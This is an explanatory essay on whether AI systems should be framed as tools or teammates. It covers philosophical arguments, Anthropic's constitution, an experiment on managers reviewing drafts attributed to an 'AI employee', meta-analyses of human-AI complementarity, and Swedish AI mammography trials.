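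Supporters of the term "teammate" often answer objections by pointing to dogs. The opening post of *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an online discussion in a professional group for research on human-AI-robot teams, mentions search-and-rescue teams as the usual example of a teammate without human cognitive abilities. The example is a better answer to objections about mental models than to objections about stakes. A rescue dog wants its reward, grows attached to its handler and can get hurt in the rubble, so it has more to lose than a scan-reading system does.

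Having something to lose also makes a teammate easier to rely on. A temporary doctor may care little about the hospital, but her colleagues can rely on her partly because she could lose her licence over a serious mistake. Software can't be deterred this way, so the hospital has to rely on tests and past performance, as it does with a scanner, and on the people and companies that do have something to lose. This is a good reason to treat AI as equipment when deciding who is liable for an error, but the radiologist may still be able to coordinate with the system much as she would with a colleague.

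A machine also does not have to be capable for people to feel part of a team with it. In an earlier paper, Nass and his co-authors (1996) predicted that computer users would see a computer as a teammate if they shared an identity with it and the two depended on each other. A very simple program could meet those conditions while lacking everything that Groom and Nass later required of a teammate.

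### Appliances under human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should not use "teammate" as a metaphor for AI. In his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) he recommends other metaphors, including "supertools" and "active appliances". He thinks designers who make computers imitate people neglect what computers do better than people. Designers who give the scan-reading system a friendly voice, for example, may spend less time on its ability to compare a spot with a million earlier scans. He also wants users to be able to see what a machine is about to do and stop it.

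Shneiderman considers a high level of automation compatible with a high degree of human control, so he does not ask for less automation. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer chooses the picture and presses the button. The ten-level scale can't represent this combination, because each higher level of automation leaves the person with less control.

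Much of his evidence comes from the history of products. Surgeons guide the instruments of a surgical robot from a console, and the robot does not decide where to cut. Some banks gave their early cash machines human names, such as Tillie the Teller, but customers now use plain machines with buttons. These examples don't compare a teammate design with a tool design for the same job. Hundreds of millions of people also now use AI by conversing with it. The popularity of chatbots weakens the lesson from the cash machines, though it doesn't make chatbots easy to control.

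Etzioni also prefers "powerful tool", because he thinks the word "partner" encourages people to attribute human qualities to AI. He accepts that people and AI can have a symbiotic relationship, but not a partnership. He has seen courts too ready to accept a system's output and doctors too ready to dismiss it. A radiologist who thinks of the system as a mere tool could also dismiss its output too readily.

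People may not use a system as a tool just because it is called one. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) observe in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* that knowledge workers approach conversational systems as tools but interact with them in ways that resemble human social interaction.

### Who chooses the machine's goals?

In "Do We Collaborate With What We Design?" (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue that we do not. In their view, collaborators have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, because each can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. A machine may have a good deal of freedom in the means it uses, but at least one person has always chosen its ends.

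Evans and her co-authors describe AI in the workplace as mainly an extension of capital rather than labour, since the employer will usually own a worker's AI "co-worker". If a hospital's managers set its scan-reading system to recommend fewer biopsies to save money, a radiologist may treat the system's advice as a colleague's opinion about the patient, even though it partly reflects the hospital's budget.

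Collaborators may not need similar status. A professor and a student can collaborate, and junior doctors spend much of the day pursuing goals that other people set. But unlike a scan-reading system, a junior doctor can object, resign or report the hospital to a regulator, and she is responsible for what she does.

The argument about hidden goals is stronger. It does not depend on status and applies to any system whose owner and user want different things. Calling the system a tool would not reveal the budget target, so the radiologist would still need to know who set the threshold and why.

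### The people behind the training data

Sarkar argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) that the phrase takes credit away from people. By 11 December 2022, Google Scholar listed more than 2,250 papers with the exact words "human-AI collaboration", and Sarkar found that the phrase's use was rising steadily on DBLP, an index of computer science papers. These counts measure how popular the phrase had become, but not what writers meant by it or whether it misled anyone.

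Sarkar points out that ordinary software involves two main groups of workers, those who make it and those who use it. Almost every AI system also depends on a third group, who label the examples it learns from. He cites a *Time* magazine investigation, which found that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labelled material for ChatGPT's toxicity filters, and that the work left many of them with lasting mental health problems.

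Highly trained people do this work too. Sarkar cites interviews with AI developers whose data came from field workers such as farmers, radiologists and oncologists. The developers called these workers "lazy" and "non-compliant", and tried to improve the data through surveillance and penalties instead of discussing it with them. If the hospital's system learned from scans that other radiologists had marked, the radiologist who "collaborates" with it is using their judgement, though their names do not appear on her report. Sarkar concludes that human-AI collaboration is really collaboration between humans, "distanced and disguised".

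He considers whether developers can do without labellers. Some systems learn from computer-generated images or by playing games against themselves, but these methods work only where developers have a good mathematical model or a clear score. Text and pictures from the internet also come from people, many of whom never agreed to this use.

Sarkar's evidence strongly supports crediting and paying data workers, but it gives weaker support for calling AI a "tool". His own description of tools leaves out the labellers, so the new word would not draw attention to them. He accepts that changing the terminology will not solve the problems he describes. He would also tolerate "collaborator" if it acknowledged the people whose skills the system replays, and he grants that supporters of that word mean well, since they offer it as an alternative to a future in which machines replace people.

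Sarkar also doubts that AI resembles a human collaborator, partly because language models learned from text alone. Many models now learn from images and sound too, as he expected.

### Bratman's conditions applied to an AI agent

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a stricter test than Klein and colleagues do. In "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), he asked what distinguishes singing a duet or painting a house together from acting side by side. He named three conditions: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support. For simplicity, he concentrated on pairs with no structure of authority, but he accepted that an orchestra following its conductor can also cooperate in this sense, so unequal rank does not rule a machine out.

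One can dispute whether a machine meets any of the three conditions, because Bratman states them in terms of what the participants intend and know. The two commitments are also harder to meet than responsiveness, even judged by behaviour alone. One case is the clinic's AI agent, which requests old scans, drafts reports and books a biopsy once the radiologist approves.

Mutual responsiveness means each party adjusts to what the other intends and does, and knows the other is trying to do the same. If the radiologist says the old scan is at a different hospital, the agent changes its request. She learns to check the dates the agent tends to get wrong. The agent can be very responsive within one task, but it will miss anything that doesn't reach it as data, such as a worried look.

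Whether the agent "tries" and "knows" depends on what those words mean. On a functional view, it knows that the radiologist is adjusting to it if it uses that information to predict what she will do. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* sets a stricter standard. It argues that agency requires forethought, intention and the ability to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct, and that machines currently lack these. Agents do write and revise plans, so the disagreement is partly about whether such plans count as forethought or only look like it.

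An agent's commitment to the joint activity is more doubtful. In Bratman's theory, each participant intends that they do the activity together, and an intention is a settled plan. A person who has one works out the steps, keeps going through distractions and rules out conflicting options. An agent can do much of this for a single case. It can work through dozens of steps to finish a report, and try another route when a hospital doesn't answer. An agent's lack of a personal stake doesn't by itself rule out commitment, because Bratman lets participants have different reasons. A painter who works only for the wages can still be committed to painting the house.

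But the agent's goal came from an instruction, and a new instruction could replace it at once. The supplier might also update the model overnight, and the "same" agent could then handle the next case differently. If Evans and her co-authors are right, any commitment here belongs to the people who chose the goal. A functionalist could answer that the goal guides the agent's work whoever supplied it, and that employees also take on goals from others.

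Commitment to mutual support means each party is ready to help the other do their part. Bratman imagines two singers who follow each other's singing but would not help if the other went wrong, and he says they are not engaged in a shared cooperative activity. Whether an AI agent meets this condition therefore depends on what it would do if its partner ran into trouble. Suppose the radiologist approves a biopsy for a patient on blood thinners, which raise the risk of bleeding. A supportive colleague would mention the blood thinners. An agent may do so if it has the list of medicines and its training or instructions favour such warnings, but the hospital can only find out by testing it. The passivity that Samu and colleagues found suggests that many systems would say nothing.

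The radiologist also has to be committed to helping the agent do its part. She may correct its mistakes only because she wants a good report. The support would then go only one way, and the condition would fail because of her attitude, whatever the machine could do.

### How Anthropic qualifies "collaborator"

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a constitution describing the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic calls Claude's broad role an "AI collaborator", which includes both answering one person's questions and doing research alongside many other AI systems. Anthropic warns that the term isn't ideal, because it can imply more shared ownership of the work than Claude generally has.

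The constitution also says Claude should treat instructions from a business that builds a product on it much as an employee would treat those from a fairly trusted employer. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since Claude is not paid, cannot quit as a person can and does not consent as a person does. The scan-reading system differs from the junior doctor in these ways too.

Anthropic's collaborator is plainly subordinate in matters of control. Claude may decline work it judges wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee it. A business can restrict what Claude does for the public, though it may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. A person chatting with Claude is therefore using a "collaborator" whose limits are set by both Anthropic and the business, as Evans and her co-authors would expect. The document states what Anthropic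 intends, and testing is needed to show whether Claude behaves that way.

### Sidekicks, handlers and degrees of teammate

Some researchers reject the choice between "teammate" and "tool". Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, find the debate "quite sterile" for people who have to build systems. They propose the term "sidekick", after characters such as Batman's Robin and Alfred, who do some of the hero's work and make the rest easier. A sidekick takes over chores that don't need a human brain, fits into the user's way of working, learns from feedback and stays within its competence. The user can turn its help on or off. In the clinic, a sidekick would fetch old scans and fill in forms without being asked, but leave the biopsy to the radiologist.

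Bruni and colleagues describe three prototypes for the American military. ALFRED picks out and summarises useful information from hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts. CHEWBACCA shows step-by-step instructions in augmented-reality glasses, so that junior Navy mechanics can repair aircraft as experts would. MAVERICK helps missile-defence analysts explore data from simulations.

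Bruni and colleagues arrived at their design principles by reviewing more than a dozen of their own projects and then voting among themselves. They report no trial in which a sidekick did better than a tool or a teammate, and they leave comparisons with other design frameworks to later work. Two of the paper's three authors work for Aptima, which owns the trademark "Sidekick". Most of their advice would also suit any well-made tool. Still, one clear advantage of "sidekick" over "teammate" is that nobody expects a sidekick to be in charge.

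*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) keeps the idea of a team but describes people as "handlers" of autonomous and opaque AI systems. The word calls to mind a dog handler, who cannot follow the dog's reasoning but learns its habits and is responsible for what it does.

Another proposal distinguishes teammates from tools by how long they work with someone. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) attributes it to Hughes and Habli, who note that real teams last longer than one interaction. By this test, a chatbot that a radiologist consults once is a tool, while a system that works with her for years might be a teammate. But duration cannot be enough, because she may also keep the same stethoscope for years.

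Other writers treat the difference as a matter of degree. In 2018 Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons proposed a measure called "teammate-likeness", the extent to which a person perceives a machine as a teammate and not just a tool. The title of a 2025 set of essays in an engineering psychology journal, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, also implies degrees, and it treats the choice as one for designers. Designers could choose differently for each function of a system. A hospital might want the system to act purely as a tool when it measures a spot, giving the same result for every user on every day, but more like a colleague when the radiologist is about to approve a biopsy for the wrong patient.

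## Does the label change how people behave?

In an experiment with 813 managers, calling an AI system an "employee" made no measurable difference, on average, to how well they checked its work (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, 2026). But when managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts read that an AI employee had drafted some documents, they caught fewer errors, asked more often for someone else to review the work, and took less responsibility for it themselves.

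A label can change what people think of a system and what they do with its output. The effect on what people do matters more to a patient or a customer, but few experiments have measured it.

### AI agents on the organisation chart

Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" for an AI agent with a standing role in an organisation, including set tasks, access to data and sometimes the authority to act. Another company would often call the same software a tool. Their invented example is an accounts assistant named Heath Ledger, with a job description and a monthly performance review. It matches invoices to purchase orders, recommends whether to pay them, and can schedule an invoice for the next payment run on its own. A human manager is in the loop because she must sign off before any money leaves the company.

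The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or "work chart", a newer kind of chart that can include both people and AI.

The figures probably overstate how common the practice is among companies in general. The researchers recruited managers through a commercial network of experts, and more than half worked for companies with over 1,000 employees. Agents appeared on charts most often at large companies and in technology and financial services, and those two industries made up about a third of the sample.

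Companies that put agents on the chart often still call AI a tool. Among managers who reported agents on a chart, 76% said their organisation framed AI as a tool, and 51% said it framed AI as a teammate. According to Fortune (2026), the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers, then withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash.

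### The same drafts from a tool, an AI employee and a person

About a week after the survey, 857 of the original 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Human resources managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budgets. The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups, which saw the same documents with different introductions. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The researchers excluded 44 managers who failed an attention check.

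The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines two others. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision is the share of her flags that marked a real error:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if a budget has ten errors and a manager flags six passages, four of them correctly, her recall is 0.40, her precision is 0.67 and her F1 score is 0.50. Missing errors and flagging correct passages both lower the F1 score.

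The table shows how the ALEX-3 group's results differed from the tool group's. All differences are in percentage points, with F1 scaled from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Tool group's average, all managers | Difference, all managers | Difference, no AI agents on chart | Difference, AI agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 48 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Planted errors caught (recall) | 41% | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
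| Flags that were correct (precision) | 70% | −2.6 | −1.2 | −7.7 |
| Asked for another review, with a possible penalty | 46% | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Across all managers, the difference in F1 was close to zero. The margin of error makes an average fall of more than about four points unlikely, but a small effect is still possible.

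At companies with AI agents on the organization chart, managers who thought a tool had written the drafts caught about 37% of the planted errors, while those who thought ALEX-3 had written them caught about 30%. Both groups missed most of the errors, so calling the system a tool would not have made these managers good reviewers.

Almost everyone asked for another review when there was no penalty for asking. The researchers then added stakes, so that a manager who asked gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if she had caught more. At companies with agents on the chart, half of the tool group still asked, compared with about 72% of the ALEX-3 group.

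Wiles, a professor at Boston University, interprets this as managers passing the job on. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But under these rules, asking for help was sensible for a manager who had missed most of the errors. Managers in the same subgroup checked less well with ALEX-3 than with the tool, but the share whose choice about asking for help matched how well they had done was about 17 percentage points higher. The experiment did not show whether a second reviewer would have caught what they missed.

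The managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the leadership and the AI system. In the subgroup, the manager's own share fell from about 51 points with the tool to about 42 with ALEX-3, while the AI system's rose from about 19 to 27. As Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin goes wrong, people at the company ask why Kevin made a mistake.

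Wiles compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People normally blame themselves for mistakes they make in a spreadsheet, but if it had a name, they might start to blame Steve. There is some support for this explanation, because managers in the ALEX-3 group were no more confident about signing off the documents than those in the tool group. Greater trust in the system therefore probably doesn't explain why the subgroup checked less well. This would distinguish the effect from ordinary automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output too readily.

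The word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result either, because managers in the subgroup who thought the human Alex had drafted the documents did no worse than those who thought a tool had. Managers apparently treated ALEX-3's drafts as someone else's work, without checking them as they would a subordinate's.

### Limits of the subgroup result

Researchers who find no effect in a whole sample can often find one in some subgroup by chance, so it matters whether Wiles and colleagues chose this subgroup in advance. They registered the experiment in January 2026, before it began. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three descriptions and the outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so readers cannot tell from the registration whether the subgroup analysis was preregistered. Wiles and colleagues do not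 say that they registered it, though they call it their main analysis of differences between managers and did ask about organisation charts before the experiment.

The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the managers who submitted reviews came from companies with agents on the chart, the accuracy result depends on about 55 people in each of the three groups. The contrast between the two kinds of company is statistically strong for requests for another review, reasonably strong for errors caught, and weak for responsibility, where a difference of that size could more easily be chance.

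The researchers also did not assign managers to companies at random. Companies with agents on their charts tended to be larger, and their managers more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that the same pattern did not arise from company size, work in the technology industry or daily use of AI. They report no similar check for seniority, although 43% of the managers in the subgroup were below director level, compared with 30% of the rest.

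The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool and had used it to draft the documents themselves. The other group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an assistant that has been there for six months. Length of service can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers in the subgroup checked his drafts no less well. But the experiment tested the whole arrangement, including who did the drafting, so its results may not apply to a company that changes only the label. About a quarter of the tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had written the drafts, which may have hidden part of any effect.

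Published accounts disagree on the size of the effect. In the March draft, the 16% figure is the fall in the F1 score, from 44 to about 37. Judging by the draft's recall figures, the number of errors caught fell by about 19%. HCAMag, reporting on a July version newly subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", says error detection fell by about 16% and notes that the label barely mattered to most managers.

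BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors and refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers, but doesn't mention that the 18% figure comes from a subgroup. The survey had more than 1,200 participants, while the experiment had 813 usable ones. Fortune reported that putting AI agents on organisation charts was making human employees worse at their jobs. That claim is too strong, because the experiment did not vary whether agents appeared on charts.

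Three of the draft's four authors work at the research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on how to use AI. The fourth, Wiles, is at a university. On the institute's website, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that the challenge is how to integrate AI agents into work, not whether to adopt them. A warning about organisation charts fits that message because it gives companies a reason to seek advice on redesigning their work. The result may still be right, but this is a reason to want a replication by researchers with no clients to advise.

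### Attitudes to an AI "teammate"

Other researchers have examined whether calling an AI system a "teammate" makes people readier to accept it. They expected the word to affect acceptance by changing how much of a mind people attribute to the system. They measured how much agency (the ability to plan and pursue goals) and conscious experience (the ability to feel) people attributed to it.

The research began with a survey of 751 American employees who used AI at least once a week. Each employee chose one system and rated how much they considered it a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw it more as a teammate also attributed more agency and experience to it, and those who attributed more agency to it found it more useful and easier to use. The survey could not establish which came first. Employees may find a system useful because they consider it a teammate, or they may come to consider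 it a teammate because it has been useful.

The researchers then tested the words with vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined situation. In one experiment, 485 students read that a person or an AI system was joining their team as a "teammate" or as "support". The word made no difference to how much agency they attributed to a human newcomer. They attributed slightly more agency to an AI newcomer called a "teammate" than to one called "support" (4.68 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The word had no clear effect on whether students thought the AI could feel.

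The last experiment, with 505 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "tool". Calling the AI a teammate had two opposite effects on acceptance. Students attributed more agency to an AI teammate than to an AI tool, and those who attributed more agency to the AI also rated it higher. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives the label's indirect effect through agency, which was positive. The direct effect, which was negative, is the difference between the two labels that remains after controlling for how much agency and experience the students attributed to the AI.

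| What students rated | Effect of "teammate" through agency | Remaining direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the AI | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interacting with it | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact with it | +0.13 | −0.35 |

For all three ratings, the loss is larger than the gain through agency. Before the researchers separated the two effects, the label was not significantly related to two of the three ratings. An employer who renames a tool a "teammate" therefore has little reason to expect staff to use it more.

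The same experiment also found indirect gains in trust. Students thought an AI teammate was more capable of acting by itself, which went with more trust in its reliability. They also thought it was more capable of feeling, which went with more trust that it would care about them. It is a mistake to trust a system in this second way if it doesn't care about anyone, and an employer who encouraged staff to do so would be misleading them.

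The coefficients warrant caution. The researchers randomly assigned the label, but not how much agency students saw in the AI, so the link between agency and acceptance is a correlation even in the experiments. They also removed nearly half of the students in each experiment, mostly for inattention or misremembering the story. If one label was easier to remember than the other, the students who remained in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The negative direct effect did not appear consistently in the other two studies.

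Nobody knows what causes the negative effect. Flathmann and colleagues found in 2023 that calling AI a teammate could make people uncomfortable, and one possible reason is that it makes them worry about their jobs. The managers who read about ALEX-3 didn't report more of this worry than those who read about a tool, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the managers were mostly senior and enthusiastic about AI, and only about a fifth were worried about their jobs.

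The researchers suggest "support" or "assistant" as a compromise between "tool" and "teammate". This is plausible, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool". Their distinction between presenting a system as a teammate and people seeing it as one is more useful. A hospital can call its scan-reading system a teammate, but whether radiologists see it that way may depend much more on how often it has been right.

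### From experiments to ordinary work

People's attitudes to a label are a poor guide to how well they will check the work. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, reading about ALEX-3 raised the share of all managers who felt comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58%, but didn't change how many errors they caught. Managers in the subgroup checked less well, yet they were no more or less keen to adopt AI, excited about it or willing to learn to use it. A company that surveyed its staff about a new AI colleague could therefore get reassuring answers and miss a decline in checking.

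The survey of managers did find that where leaders described AI as a teammate or employee, managers were more optimistic and keener to adopt it, but also more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how their organisation would use it. Krass presents the loss of trust as a consequence of treating agents as employees, but the survey shows only that the two occur together. Companies that plan to cut staff may also be more likely to talk about AI employees, and their managers could be worried about the cuts.

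The experiment with managers is closer to ordinary work than the vignettes, in which students only imagined working with an AI system. The managers looked for real errors in the kind of document they review in their jobs. But their company was fictional too, and they had 20 minutes with an assistant they had never used before. A manager who had corrected Heath Ledger's invoices every week for a year would know the errors it tends to make, and its name might no longer affect how she checked its work. She might equally have stopped reading the invoices by then, regardless of what the company called the assistant.

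Wiles recommends that companies give each AI agent one human owner who is responsible for what it does. Wiles and colleagues also want minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work, so that asking for a second opinion doesn't replace a careful first reading. In a clinic, the radiologist's name could appear on every report the system drafts, and she could be required to open the images before approving a biopsy. These remedies follow from the explanation that managers check less when they feel less responsible, but the experiment did not test the remedies.

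## Do people and AI decide better together than either alone?

People usually perform better with an AI system's help than without it, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A hospital can find out whether software helps its radiologist by comparing her results with and without it. But the hospital must also test the software by itself to find out whether the two should read scans together.

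Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Many studies can't detect it because they don't test the AI alone.

### One hundred scans

In an invented example, a radiologist and an AI system each read the same 100 scans and say whether there is a tumour. The radiologist is right on 80 and the system on 85. Both are wrong on 5. So both are right on 70, only the radiologist is right on 10, and only the system is right on 15. They disagree on the 25 scans that only one of them gets right.

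If the pair keeps every answer on which the two agree, it is certain to get 70 right and 5 wrong. The rest of its score depends on p, the share of disagreements that it settles correctly:

Pair's score = 70 + 25p

The pair beats the radiologist if p is above 40%, but it beats the system only if p is above 60%.

| How the pair settles the 25 disagreements | Settled correctly | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|
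| Always follows the radiologist | 10 (40%) | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 12.5 on average (50%) | 82.5 |
| Always follows the system | 15 (60%) | 85 |
| Radiologist overrules the system 12 times and is right 8 times | 19 (76%) | 89 |
| Always picks the right answer | 25 (100%) | 95 |

Even tossing a coin to choose between the radiologist's answer and the system's would improve on her 80. A study that only compared her results with and without the system would therefore make the coin toss look like a success, although the hospital would do better to use the system alone.

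The 60% threshold is easier to understand from the radiologist's side. If she always followed the system, the pair would score 85. The pair gains a point each time she overrules the system correctly and loses one each time she overrules it wrongly, so she improves on 85 only if more than half of her overrulings are right. She is right in only 10 of the 25 disagreements, so she can't do this by overruling at random. She needs some clue to which of the system's answers are wrong.

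An AI system's stated confidence can help people judge when to rely on it. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured this with AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When AUC was 0.1 higher, the odds that a participant and the AI together outperformed either alone were about 50% higher. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate systems therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong.

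### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 results in all.

The researchers combined them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

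| Combination compared with the better of the two | Results pooled | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks (choosing an option or giving a number) | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work, such as writing) | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

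The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because its confidence interval includes zero. But the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often combine work that needs human insight with filling in routine details, which a machine does well.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a larger difference. One set of experiments kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

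Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But a similar pattern could arise if people simply give their own opinions too much weight. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and favoring one's own opinion does much more harm when the AI is better at the task than when the person is.

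In most of the experiments, people and AI also both did the same work. Only three gave them separate parts of the task in advance. In one of these, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI model estimated how likely it and a person were to classify each image correctly. It classified the images where its own estimated chance was higher and passed the rest to the person. Together they scored 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote without it.

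If a hospital used Hemmer's method, the system would select some scans to read without a radiologist ever seeing them. The hospital would gain accuracy by fully automating those readings, but it would lose human control over them.

An average score also counts all errors equally, although a missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary second scan. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including a person in high-stakes work can be worthwhile if that person prevents rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. People may also have reasons other than accuracy to keep control.

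The systems in these experiments differed considerably from today's. Deep learning models, which are large neural networks, produced 198 of the 370 results. Another 65 came from experiments in which researchers simulated an AI, and the rest came from simpler statistical models. The combined loss was close to zero for deep learning (−0.02) and large for the simpler models (−0.59). The benefit to people may be smaller than 0.64, because the researchers found signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped.

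### The same questions about generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models and image generators. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

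This second figure rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. It doesn't prove that combinations have become worse since the first review, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the experiments covered different tasks. But on average, generative AI has not produced the joint advantage that the 2024 results for creation tasks encouraged people to expect.

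The update covers only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. A newer model might give better advice, but it might also be so much better than the person that her changes to its advice do more harm.

OpenAI's models did most of the work of the review itself, screening the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from Anthropic checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

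Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both comparisons. People also benefited more in experiments where the AI gave explanations, a pattern the 2024 review had not found. The researchers did not correct for the number of patterns they tested, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways, so these findings are ideas to test in new experiments.

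Practice may also help if people learn whether their answers were right. Six researchers re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and recorded, among other things, whether participants received this outcome feedback. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), identifies outcome feedback together with explanations as a promising way to raise joint performance. That would make sense in the clinic, because a radiologist who never hears the biopsy results can't learn in which disagreements she tends to be right, and p may not change for years.

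### Breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

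In mammography screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading work fell by 44%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* by Sánchez (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) gives the final results. Interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next round, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result.

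The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports about 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening. The trial's confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and they succeeded. They used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

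MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show complementarity. Gommers said in a statement that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI. That is correct, but no result could have supported replacement, because the trial didn't test it.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) looked at the AI's readings separately in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out how many cancers the hospital would have found with different first readers.

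| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone. This doesn't by itself show complementarity, because when a flag from either reader counts, adding a reader can't reduce the number of cancers found. A fair test must also count the healthy women each combination flags and the work of ruling out cancer in them.

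People did much of that sorting. At least one of the three readers flagged 6,002 women. After discussion, the radiologists called back 1,716 of them, of whom 269 had cancer. "AI alone" in this study therefore means that the AI did the first reading by itself, but it did not decide who needed a biopsy. The discussion is also a practical way to raise p, because the hospital settles a disagreement by having two people look again. Lunit, which makes the AI system, helped fund the study, but the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

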